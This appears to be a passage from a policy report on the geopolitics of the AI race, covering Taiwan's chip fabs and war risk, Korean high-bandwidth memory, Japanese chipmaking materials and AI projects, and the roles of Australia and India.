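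For now, TSMC is expanding mostly in Taiwan. It plans 13 new fabs there over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. It also starts its newest processes in Taiwan.

Moving chip production to Arizona weakens America's reason to defend Taiwan, but it also weakens China's AI-related reason to attack, which the Taiwanese debate tends to leave out. Once Arizona can supply American AI by itself, attacking Taiwan will no longer slow the United States down much. The American and Chinese reasons may not weaken at the same time, though. The riskiest period is probably the next few years, while American AI still depends on Taiwan and Beijing can see that dependence ending.

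### Could the race itself bring on a war?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a possible path to war. In their scenario, American labs come close to a breakthrough, or Chinese leaders believe they have. Those leaders conclude that China cannot catch up with the chips it has and that the American lead will soon be permanent. An attack on Taiwan would then serve two aims, unification and slowing American AI. China would have reason to act soon, because each new fab in Arizona would make an attack less effective at slowing American AI.

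The political calendar adds to the concern about war. Xi has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds its congress late that year, and Taiwan and the United States have presidential elections in 2028.

There are good reasons to think Beijing would hold back. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves list China's weak economy and its military's corruption scandals and lack of combat experience. Chinese leaders may also regard talk of AGI as hype. And they have less reason to panic if their companies are keeping up. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks they are, citing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026.

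War games offer only weak support for the view that an AI race could lead to war over Taiwan. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a simulation in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. This increase reflects the game's assumptions more than anything a Chinese government has done, and the game's creators admit that it is a flawed tool for prediction.

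Timing is a further problem with this scenario. Stopping the flow of chips would affect the data centres American companies planned to build next year, but not those already running. If the United States were three months from a decisive breakthrough, an attack would come too late to prevent it. If the breakthrough were ten years away, China would have time to build up its own industry instead. Attacking would make sense only between these extremes, and Chinese leaders would have to be confident they were in that range before starting a war that might go nuclear.

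### What would a blockade or invasion do to AI?

In the best-known estimate, Bloomberg Economics puts the overall economic cost of a war over Taiwan at $10 trillion, or 10% of the world's 2024 output. The Lowy Institute notes that this far exceeds the economic toll of the war in Ukraine or the Covid-19 pandemic. The effects on AI alone are harder to estimate, but the state of the supply chain roughly suggests the order in which they would occur.

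In the first months, American models would keep working because most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. But the supply of new chips would be disrupted. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, so even with a stockpile of finished processors, the company would be short of other parts. TSMC's Arizona factories would keep making dies, but without access to the company's packaging lines in Taiwan, they would depend on how many Intel and others could package.

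China would also lose supplies, because the smuggled processors it relies on are largely Nvidia designs made in Taiwan.

After a year or so, the damage to American AI would be serious. Labs that had planned on several times more compute would have to choose between research and serving paying customers, and they would be unable to replace some of their older chips as they failed. Money might also run short, because the technology companies that pay for data centres would be facing a worldwide slump.

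A blockade of Taiwan would let China gain on the United States in compute, but slowly. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China would have to increase its stock of compute roughly sevenfold to match the American stock, even if the latter had stopped growing. Nvidia could lose nine-tenths of its output and still make more than twice as much as Huawei, provided someone could package the chips. Huawei would probably lose its supply of foreign memory in a war as well. A blockade could therefore stop the American lead in compute from growing long before China caught up. If AI was already doing most of the research by then, the United States might pull further ahead with the chips it already had.

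Over several years, the outcome would depend on who rebuilt faster. Wei says it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach full production. American fabs already under construction would have a head start, though they would be cut off from TSMC's main research base. China would have SMIC and its own equipment makers, but could no longer hope to buy from TSMC.

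Much would also depend on whether the fabs survived. After a blockade, they could restart once fuel and materials arrived again, perhaps within months. An invasion could destroy them or scatter the engineers who run them, and the United States and China would then have to rebuild with what they had elsewhere.

### A partner without recognition

China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and in May 2026 Xi told Trump that Taiwan was "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations". Only about a dozen states recognise Taiwan. The United States is not one of them, and no treaty obliges it to defend the island.

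This makes even simple cooperation awkward. A "silicon" alliance needs Taiwan more than any other country, but when Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025, Taiwan attended as a special guest, according to Asia Times, and the founding declaration contained nothing new about its status. The following month, Taiwan and the United States issued a joint statement endorsing the declaration. Taiwan has not signed the declaration and for now is only an observer, though American officials have hinted that it may sign later.

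Taiwan aligns with Washington through its own export controls. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list, so Taiwanese firms need a licence to sell them sensitive technology. It has also long required TSMC's foreign fabs to stay at least one generation behind those at home. This protects both the technology and Taiwan's "silicon shield", the security it gains from other countries' dependence on its chips.

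The United States and Taiwan reached a trade and investment deal in January 2026. Because they have no formal relations, they signed it through the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart, which serve as unofficial embassies. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in the American chip and AI industries. Sources differ on a second $250 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) calls it additional investment, while the Stimson Center describes it as credit from Taiwan's government to the same firms. If it is credit, the combined total of $500 billion may count some of the money twice.

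In return, Taiwanese companies that build enough in the United States can avoid its national security tariffs on chips. Taiwan's government has resisted going much further, and in February it called moving 40% of its chip capacity to America "impossible". Still, it has little room to refuse. It could in principle bring American AI to a standstill by withholding chips, but it would be threatening the only country likely to fight for it.

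## What do Japan and South Korea supply that the leaders need?

South Korean companies make more than four-fifths of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Japanese companies make many of the machines and materials that every advanced chip factory uses, including TSMC's in Taiwan. Both countries rely on the United States for defence and sell a great deal to China, which has punished each of them before.

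### What high-bandwidth memory does

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and in AI the fetching is often the slow part. A language model generates text one small piece at a time, and the processor has to reread the parameters the model uses for each piece. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at one byte each, the processor has to read 100 gigabytes per piece of text.

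An ordinary server memory module delivers around 45 gigabytes a second, so one module would need more than two seconds for the job. A single stack of HBM3E, the generation that still earns most of the industry's revenue, delivers about 1,200 gigabytes a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). A processor with eight stacks would need about a hundredth of a second. (Servers use several ordinary modules at once, so the gap in practice is smaller, but it is still large.)

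HBM is fast because its connection to the processor is wide. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary module. To make a stack, manufacturers grind memory dies thinner than a human hair, pile up eight or more, and run thousands of vertical wires through the silicon.

Stacking also makes HBM hard to produce, because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding properly, a stack of 12 works about 89% of the time. At 95% a layer, only about 54% of stacks work, and every failure wastes the good dies in the stack. Tom's Hardware lists bonding, warping and slow improvement in yields among the likely obstacles for a newcomer. A manufacturer also can't sell its stacks until a customer such as Nvidia has tested and approved them, which can take many months.

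Experience doesn't guarantee approval either. Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, spent more than a year trying to get Nvidia to approve its HBM3E. According to the research firm TrendForce, SK Hynix had trouble in 2026 with the data signals in its next-generation memory, HBM4, which delayed approval and pushed full production into the third quarter.

### Who makes it

Only three companies sell HBM in large volumes. The table shows their shares of HBM revenue alongside figures for all DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) reports the HBM shares from Counterpoint Research, and *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports the DRAM figures from TrendForce.

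| Company | Country | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 | All DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | South Korea | 50% | 28.7% |
| Samsung | South Korea | 33% | 37.8% |
| Micron | United States | 18% | 20.6% |

SK Hynix had 64% of the HBM market a year earlier but may already have lost first place. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. Bernstein based these figures on regional export statistics, so they are rough. Which company is ahead hardly matters for the race, since both are South Korean.

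Micron is an American supplier of HBM, but it couldn't replace Korean shipments if they stopped. It has less than a fifth of the market and makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan, so a war over Taiwan would reduce its output too.

Buyers are worried about running short. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 major customers, and its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter, which is very rare in manufacturing (Hsiao 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). The three companies have also moved 18–28% of their DRAM capacity to HBM, which Digital Today reports has made ordinary memory scarce and expensive too.

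### Can China make its own?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on how many AI processors Huawei can build, according to Wccftech, which reports that the company has relied on Samsung chips stockpiled before American export controls. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is the most likely Chinese source of replacements.

CXMT began making small quantities of HBM3E in 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two Chinese designers of AI processors, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, are testing it and could use it in products in 2027, though The Investor notes that none of the companies has confirmed this. CXMT reportedly plans to start mass production at the end of 2026.

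CXMT's yields are still poor, at 20% to 30% according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). The lower figure seems to combine losses at two stages, since about 30% of the memory dies are usable and about 70% of the output then survives stacking and packaging, which leaves roughly 21%. CXMT also has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it must print its finest patterns in several passes, and each pass adds cost and chances for error.

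A Korean company would struggle to sell a product with yields like these, but CXMT may manage because its customers cannot legally buy the Korean version and Beijing badly wants a domestic supply. In late November, though, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei already ships what it calls its own HBM but doesn't name the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is new domestic supply.

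CXMT's product is closer in speed to HBM3, which SK Hynix began mass-producing in 2022. Samsung has been shipping HBM4 since February 2026. That puts China about four years behind in performance, and low yields could limit its output for some time after it catches up. The lead is valuable to South Korea but not permanent, and CXMT has already sold DDR4, an older type of memory, at half the market price.

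### South Korea's own models

The South Korean government also supports companies that build models. Its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, launched in 2025, is an elimination contest that began with five groups of companies and a combined 200 billion won ($150 million) in support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The total budget up to 2027 is 530 billion won ($390 million), according to 吳 (2026) in *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型*. Much of the support is not cash but Nvidia processors and data, including unpublished data from the defence and foreign ministries.

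Teams in South Korea's national AI foundation model race have to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 the government eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver Cloud had used a component from a Chinese open-weight model. In The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), a vice-minister said that a team that borrowed an open model should have wiped the model's weights and retrained it on its own data. The start-up Motif Technologies then joined the three remaining teams.

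All four teams' models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable models. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) names them, and *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives their scores on the Intelligence Index, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.

| Model | Developer | Score | Result in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
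| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies | 47 | Eliminated |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage | 37 | Advanced |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 35 | Advanced |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research | 31 | Advanced |

The government eliminated Motif 3, the model with the best benchmark score. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the experts and users who awarded the rest rated Motif lower on practical usefulness. The result is still odd for a project meant to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Motif 3's score was about 75% of Opus 4.6's, and the score of the weakest team still in the contest was about half of Opus 4.6's.

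Officials have more or less admitted that the target is out of reach. After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April, they concluded that the competition had moved beyond it. The government now plans a separate frontier programme from March 2027, in which it would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), nearly nine times the first project's budget. Most of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, and the participating companies would have to match the state's funding, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

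Even this programme aims only to compete with the leading Chinese open models. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, Lee (2026) quotes a Korea University professor who doubts that the older project will have a purpose if the new one succeeds, since companies and ministries will use the better model. The older project will continue anyway, and the government expects to choose two finalists in February.

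South Korea's motive for building its own AI model is partly defensive. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) describes how fear of losing access to foreign models has sped up Seoul's effort to control the AI that protects its power grids and networks. The threat from North Korean hackers gives it good reason to want that control. But neither the United States nor China depends on Korean models, while losing Korean memory chips would affect both immediately.

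### What Japan supplies to every chip factory

Japan's contribution is less visible because it comes earlier in the process. To print one layer of a chip, a machine spreads a light-sensitive liquid called photoresist over a silicon wafer. A lithography machine shines a pattern onto it, and the first machine washes away the resist that the light has changed. An etching machine then cuts the pattern into the material underneath. Chipmakers need both of the other machines to make chips with ASML's lithography machines.

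The shares below are rounded industry estimates from the mid-2020s.

| Product | Japanese share of world sales | Main Japanese suppliers | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it | About 90% | Tokyo Electron | Small Korean and Chinese makers, mostly for older chips |
| Etching machines | About a quarter | Tokyo Electron | Lam Research and Applied Materials in the United States |
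| Photoresists | About 90%, and more for the finest patterns | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | DuPont in the United States, Dongjin Semichem in South Korea |
| Silicon wafers | About half | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO | Companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea |

Coating machines and photoresists are chokepoints, but etching machines are not, because American companies lead that market. Wafers are a partial chokepoint because the other producers are competent but could not double their output quickly.

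Japan also has near-monopolies in some lesser-known products. Ajinomoto, best known for seasoning, makes almost all of the insulating film used in the base under advanced processors. Disco makes most of the grinders used to thin wafers, including wafers for HBM, so South Korea's chokepoint in HBM depends partly on Japanese equipment.

The one real test of how replaceable these products are came in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour: photoresists, hydrogen fluoride (used for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (used in displays). Korean factories kept running. Within about a year, Korean companies were making much of their own hydrogen fluoride, and imports from Japan never fully recovered. Photoresist was harder to replace, and Samsung reportedly turned to a plant in Belgium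 that was itself a Japanese joint venture.

It was a mild test, because Japan required licences but did not ban exports, and it kept approving shipments. Even so, the episode suggests that a buyer with money and good engineers can replace a fairly simple chemical much faster than a resist that has to work with a particular machine and pattern.

Japan is strong in robotics but losing ground. Japanese companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa made roughly four in ten of the world's industrial robots in the early 2020s. But China has about 2 million robots in its factories, around 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to International Federation of Robotics figures that Brookings cites, and Chinese manufacturers are taking a growing share of their home market. Robots matter mainly if the race depends on who can put AI to work in factories. Japan would then be a valuable partner, but it could not stop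 either country.

### Rapidus

Japan stopped making the most advanced logic chips in the 2000s. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with backing from Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and others, is trying to restart that production. It is building a factory in Hokkaido to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. It produced its first working test transistors in July 2025 and aims to begin mass production in 2027. By the end of 2025 the government had committed or planned about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $18 billion) in support.

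There is good reason to doubt that schedule. Rapidus is trying to skip several generations of chips, without the years of practice on older ones that taught TSMC to get good yields. It also needs large customers, who would have to rely on an untested supplier for their products. Even Samsung, with decades of experience, is far behind TSMC.

If Rapidus succeeds, it will give American chip designers a factory outside Taiwan and Japanese designers one at home. Japan will still be subject to American export rules, because the process came from IBM and the factory will use American tools.

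### Noetra

Noetra, a company majority-owned by SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda, is Japan's main attempt to build AI models. It has 44 investors, including banks, steelmakers and robot manufacturers. It aims to build models that can handle text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028, and a model that understands physical space well enough to guide machines by fiscal 2030. The government has a related target of 10 million AI-equipped robots by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

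This goal is sensible because Japan has little chance of building a better chatbot than OpenAI, but its manufacturers hold decades of factory-floor data that American labs can't scrape from the internet. Brookings points out that companies could train shared models on such data without letting it leave their plants, which matters when the companies are competitors.

Japan's economy ministry has promised up to ¥1 trillion, about $6 billion, between fiscal 2026 and 2030. Only the first two years are fixed, with an initial ¥387.3 billion, and the rest depends on annual reviews, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. The full sum would be little more than 1% of Leicht's $500 billion.

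Noetra plans to build a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors that will draw 140 megawatts. Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028. Until the cluster is running, Noetra will use computing capacity from Japanese providers.

American jurisdiction over those chips lets Washington require a licence before Nvidia ships advanced processors, even to an ally, and attach conditions to how the buyer uses them. Once the chips are running in Japan, they would be much harder to take away. Noetra is therefore most exposed between now and mid-2028, and again whenever it needs replacements or a newer generation. To put pressure on Tokyo, an American government would only need to delay the next shipment.

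### American protection and Chinese pressure

About 54,000 American troops are based in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and treaties oblige the United States to help defend both. Neither country has nuclear weapons, and both rely on an American promise to deter nuclear attacks on them, known as extended deterrence. South Korea is more closely bound to the United States in one respect, because an American general would command the combined South Korean and American forces in a war.

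North Korea has nuclear weapons, artillery within range of Seoul, and missiles that can reach every chip factory in the South. Samsung's largest memory complex is in Pyeongtaek, the same city as Camp Humphreys, the biggest American base overseas. A war in Korea could therefore cut off most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), even if the fighting had nothing to do with AI. The threat ties Seoul to Washington, but it also gives Seoul a reason to stay on decent terms with Beijing, which is North Korea's main trading partner and has some influence over it.

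China is the largest trading partner of both countries, and it has used that position against each of them:

- In 2010, after Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, shipments of Chinese rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months. Japan then bought about 90% of its rare earths from China. It responded by financing the Australian miner Lynas and building stockpiles, and cut its dependence to around 60%.
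- In 2017, after South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system called THAAD, China stopped group tours and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets of Lotte, the company that had provided the site.
- In January 2026, two months after Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action, China banned exports to Japan of goods with both civilian and military uses if they might strengthen its armed forces.

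When China retaliated against South Korea in 2017 for hosting THAAD, an American missile defense system, it punished Korean shops, tour operators and pop singers but kept buying Korean memory chips. South Korea's total exports to China rose that year. China had no other good source of memory and didn't want to hurt its own electronics factories. As the Chinese memory maker CXMT improves, South Korea's chips will protect it less from such retaliation.

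The 2026 ban is more worrying for the AI supply chain. Rare earths go into the magnets in robots and chipmaking machines, and the "dual-use" category is loose enough that Chinese officials can delay almost any shipment. Japan is better prepared than it was in 2010, but it still depends on China for most of the heavy rare earths that keep magnets working at high temperatures.

### How each has restricted chip technology to China

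In October 2022 the United States limited sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and pressed its allies to do the same, because American companies would otherwise lose the business to foreign ones. In July 2023 Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under its own rules. The rules do not name China, but it is not among the 42 friendly countries and regions exempt from the strictest procedures.

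Japan has been more reluctant to tighten its export controls further. Chinese officials reportedly warned in 2024 that they would retaliate against tighter limits on selling and servicing equipment, and Toyota worried about losing minerals it needed for cars. Japanese companies also kept selling China machines for making less advanced chips. In the year to March 2025, about 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue came from China. Japan therefore denies China the best equipment but helps it expand chipmaking that uses less advanced equipment, including some of the memory industry that CXMT depends on.

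South Korea has mostly let the United States set the export rules. In December 2024 the United States banned sales of HBM to China, including HBM made in South Korea, on the grounds that the factories use American technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a companion rule on foreign-made equipment because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea. Samsung had to stop selling older HBM to Chinese customers.

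One reason for Seoul's caution is that Samsung and SK Hynix have tens of billions of dollars in plants in China that either Washington or Beijing could cripple. Samsung makes a large share of its flash storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its DRAM in Wuxi. Those factories need American tools, which Washington let the companies import freely for several years. At the end of 2025, it replaced that permission with licences for 2026, which the companies must renew. China can also retaliate against the factories.

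Both countries signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, on the day it was founded. Japan had already signed a separate statement with the United States, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025). The declaration isn't binding, so their export rules are better evidence of how much each will cooperate.

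### Which is tied more closely, and which is harder to replace?

Japan is the more dependable partner for the United States. South Korea may need American soldiers more, but Japan sees China as its main military threat and has backed the export controls with its own law. South Korea's policy toward China varies more from one government to the next. In January 2026, President Lee Jae-myung was on a state visit to Beijing, trying to repair relations, in the same week that China announced its ban on dual-use exports to Japan. None of this suggests that South Korea would leave the alliance, but it would probably look for exceptions and delays where Japan would negotiate the details and then comply.

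If shipments of Korean memory stopped, the United States would be affected sooner. Nvidia would have only its stocks of HBM to use, because no other company has spare capacity. A new memory factory takes two to three years or more to build, and customers then spend months testing its chips. SK Hynix plans to open a packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, but it will stack dies from South Korea.

Losing Japanese supplies would take longer to affect production than losing South Korean ones, but the damage would be wider. Factories already own their coating machines, which would keep working until they needed parts. Photoresist is more urgent because it spoils within months, so nobody can stockpile several years' supply. Once it ran out, advanced production would slow down in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona, and Micron could not help because it needs the same materials. Replacing Japan completely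 would mean developing dozens of products at once, and would probably take longer than replacing South Korea.

Neither country is likely to cut off the United States, but it is more realistic that one of them would sell more to China. Japanese machines would help China gradually, as its engineers learned to use them, while Korean HBM would help within months, because Huawei could put it straight into processors. With plenty of foreign memory, Huawei could make several times as many processors, but on Epoch AI's estimates it would remain far behind Nvidia, which limits how far this would change the race. Still, no decision by any other middle power would raise China's supply of AI chips as quickly as a South Korean decision to sell it more HBM.

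## What would Australia and India add, and how firmly would each take a side?

Unlike Japan or South Korea, neither Australia nor India could halt the production of AI chips. Australia offers the United States minerals, military bases and secure sites for data centres, and would almost certainly side with it. India has more engineers and more AI users than any other country apart from the United States and China, but it avoids exclusive alliances and gets its best chips and models from abroad.

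### Australia's minerals and the refining problem

Australia mines more than a third of the world's lithium, which data centres use in backup batteries, and it has large deposits of rare earths. China refines most of the world's supply of both. A new mine does little to protect a country from Chinese export bans if the ore still has to go to China. Until April 2025, the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, Mountain Pass in California, sent most of its output to China for processing.

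Rare earths are hard to refine because they are almost identical chemically. Crushing the ore and dissolving the useful part in acid produces a solution of about 15 elements. A separation plant mixes this solution with an oily solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and repeats the step hundreds of times until each element is pure. Lynas, an Australian miner that Japan helped to finance, is the largest company outside China that does this, but its separation plant is in Malaysia. Another company, Iluka, is building a refinery in Western Australia with a government loan of A$1.65 billion (about $1.1 billion).

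Australia could make a quicker difference with gallium, which is in some of the power supplies that feed AI processors and in the lasers that carry data between them. Nobody mines gallium on its own, but it occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. It dissolves with the aluminium when a refinery treats the ore with hot caustic soda, and a refinery with the right equipment can extract it from the liquid. Australia is one of the world's largest refiners of bauxite, so the gallium already passes through its plants. China makes about 99% of the world's newly produced gallium because its refineries installed the equipment and most others didn't. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban a year later.

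Price is the other obstacle, because Chinese producers can raise output until the price falls below what a new plant elsewhere needs to stay in business. Molycorp, a former owner of Mountain Pass, went bankrupt in 2015 after rare-earth prices collapsed. In 2024 the American company Albemarle shut part of its lithium refinery in Western Australia for much the same reason.

### The October 2025 minerals agreement

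In October 2025, Trump and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed a minerals agreement that addresses both obstacles. *United States-Australia Framework For Securing of Supply in the Mining and Processing* (2025) covers separation and refining as well as mining. The two governments plan to finance projects, speed up permits and support prices, possibly with guaranteed minimum prices. They also agreed to strengthen their powers to block sales of mineral assets on national security grounds, which in practice mostly means sales to Chinese buyers.

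The announced amounts are confusing because they measure different things. Each government promised at least $1 billion within six months, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Historic critical minerals framework signed by President Trump and Prime Minister Albanese*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Closes Billion-Dollar Deals with Australia* (2025) put the joint investment at more than $3 billion and estimated the value of the projects' recoverable resources at $53 billion, before subtracting the cost of mining them. An American export bank also issued letters of interest, which are not loans, for more than $2.2 billion.

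The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a pipeline of projects worth $8.5 billion. That is about 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend in 2026, a small cost for a country that thinks it is in a race. But the agreement isn't legally binding, and either government can leave with 30 days' notice.

One of Australia's first two priority projects is a gallium plant at Wagerup in Western Australia, a venture of the American aluminium company Alcoa and the Japanese trading house Sojitz. The Pentagon agreed to help fund a gallium refinery in the state that would make 100 tonnes a year, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Signs Critical-Minerals Agreement With Australia*. That is roughly a tenth of world output and several times the roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal that American manufacturers use each year. Few other projects of this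 size could do as much to weaken a Chinese export ban, though the United States would still be exposed because it also imports gallium inside finished components.

### AUKUS, Pine Gap and the data centres

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS pact in 2021. Its best-known aim is to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its technology part, Pillar II, covers joint work on AI, quantum technology, cyber operations and other military fields. In a 2023 trial in England, the three countries flew a mixed group of drones that used AI to find and track military vehicles. Their teams swapped AI models between one another's drones and retrained the models in flight.

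This military AI is useful but far from the frontier. The change in trade rules probably matters more. Since September 2024, approved companies in the three countries have been able to trade most military technology without separate American licences. AI Frontiers expects that a leader in a military race would share its best systems with a small group of trusted countries, and these rules put Australia in that group.

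Australia belonged to that circle, but Australians still lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else. The alliance was built around submarines and intelligence, and evidently did not yet guarantee access to commercial AI models.

Australia's location is harder to replace than its technology. At Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, Australia and the United States jointly run a ground station for satellites that intercept signals and detect missile launches. The site has a direct view of satellites that cover much of Asia, including China, and is too far inland for foreign ships to listen in easily. Another station, at North West Cape, sends messages to submerged submarines. American marines and bombers also rotate through bases in the north.

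These facilities would matter in a military race, though none of them makes AI better. They would help the United States fight over Taiwan and learn what China was doing. They also make Australia a likely target in a war between the United States and China.

Large data centres are a fairly natural addition to this relationship. Australia has land, sunshine, stable courts and a government that American companies and intelligence agencies already trust. Amazon plans to invest A$20 billion ($13 billion) there between 2025 and 2029, and is building a separate cloud for the Australian government's top-secret data.

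Australia has drawbacks as a site too. Building is expensive, the best sunshine is often far from the grid, and users in Europe or America would notice a delay, though delay hardly matters for training a model. In October 2025 the government ruled out letting AI developers train on copyrighted work without permission, which discourages companies from training models there.

### Is Australia included mainly because it is an ally?

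A sceptic would point out that Australia controls no chokepoint in the AI stack. Chile and others also sell lithium, many countries can host a data centre, and no American lab would have to delay its next model if Australia left the race. On this view, Australia was one of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica because the United States routinely invites it to join such initiatives.

According to Resources Review, the Australian industry department gave "comparative strengths in critical minerals, artificial intelligence and critical technologies" as its reason for taking part. Of these, only minerals are a convincing reason for the United States to need Australia, and even then Australia's value depends on what China does. An Australian refinery is an expensive duplicate while China sells gallium and rare earths freely, but it would become one of very few alternatives if China stopped.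 Australia can therefore weaken a Chinese chokepoint without having one of its own, provided it builds the refineries before they are needed.

(Australia's real hold over China is iron ore. It supplies well over half of China's imports. But cutting those off would damage steelmaking far more than AI, and would be ruinous for Australia.)

It is easier to establish that Australia would side with the United States than how useful it would be. It banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, before most other American allies. In 2020, after it called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China restricted imports of Australian wine, barley, coal and lobsters. Australia kept its policies, found other buyers for much of what it sold, and waited until China lifted the restrictions. China never restricted iron ore, just as it had kept buying South Korean memory chips during its dispute with Seoul.

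Australia's support for the United States still has limits. China buys about a third of Australia's exports. When the Pentagon pressed Australia in 2025 to say what it would do in a war over Taiwan, the government refused to commit in advance. Australians have also become warier of the United States. In a Lowy Institute poll that year, only 36% trusted it to act responsibly in the world, although 80% still thought the alliance important for their security. A future Australian government might stay out of a particular war, but it is very hard to imagine one helping China win an AI race.

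### What India has

India's numbers are much larger than Australia's, but most need a qualification. These are rounded figures from companies, industry bodies and the Indian government.

| Measure | India's figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | About 5.8 million (2025) | Most provide software and business services |
| Chip designers | About a fifth of the world's total | Most work for foreign companies, which own the designs |
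| Pledges by Amazon, Google and Microsoft | About $67 billion (late 2025) | Amazon's $35 billion covers all its Indian businesses |
| AI chips in the government's programme | About 38,000 (early 2026) | They include older and weaker types |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | About 100 million (February 2026) | Many pay nothing |

The chip designers matter most of these for the race. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Intel have large engineering centres in cities such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad, where staff design parts of new chips and check them for errors before a foundry makes them. If those offices closed, the next generation of American processors would probably be late.

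India is weaker in AI research. In 2022, about 5% of the world's top-tier AI researchers had earned their first degree in India, compared with close to half in China, and most of those Indians worked abroad. The United States can therefore benefit from Indian talent without asking the Indian government for anything. It can also deter that talent, as it did in September 2025 with a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the skilled-worker permits that go mostly to Indians.

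The government's compute programme, the IndiaAI Mission, rents processors to start-ups and universities for less than a dollar an hour. Its 38,000 chips would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger even if each were as good as an H100, and the 20,000 more the government planned in early 2026 would not close the gap. The chips are also foreign. Bhandari (2026) notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that India's computing power comes from Nvidia and Google processors.

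Private investors promise far more. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, two Indian conglomerates announced plans for AI infrastructure. Reliance pledged about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. Such large, long-term pledges often shrink, but India has good reason to expect data centres because of its huge domestic market and the tax holiday it has offered foreign cloud companies until 2047.

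India has no frontier model. The government chose 12 companies to build Indian foundation models, according to Outlook Business, and one of the strongest, Sarvam AI, was in talks in mid-2026 to raise about $300 million. OpenAI expected to spend that much on compute about every two days. Indian models may still be worth having, because they can handle Indian languages that American labs neglect and would keep working if Washington cut off access to American models.

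India's hardware industry is also far from the frontier. Its first large commercial chip factory, which the Tata group is building in Gujarat, will make chips of 28 nanometres and above, several generations too old for AI processors. Bhandari finds that India has a modest role at nearly every layer of the AI stack. The exception is power equipment. Indian companies are among the ten largest suppliers of the backup power systems and switchgear that big data centres use, though other companies make these products too.

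### Strategic autonomy

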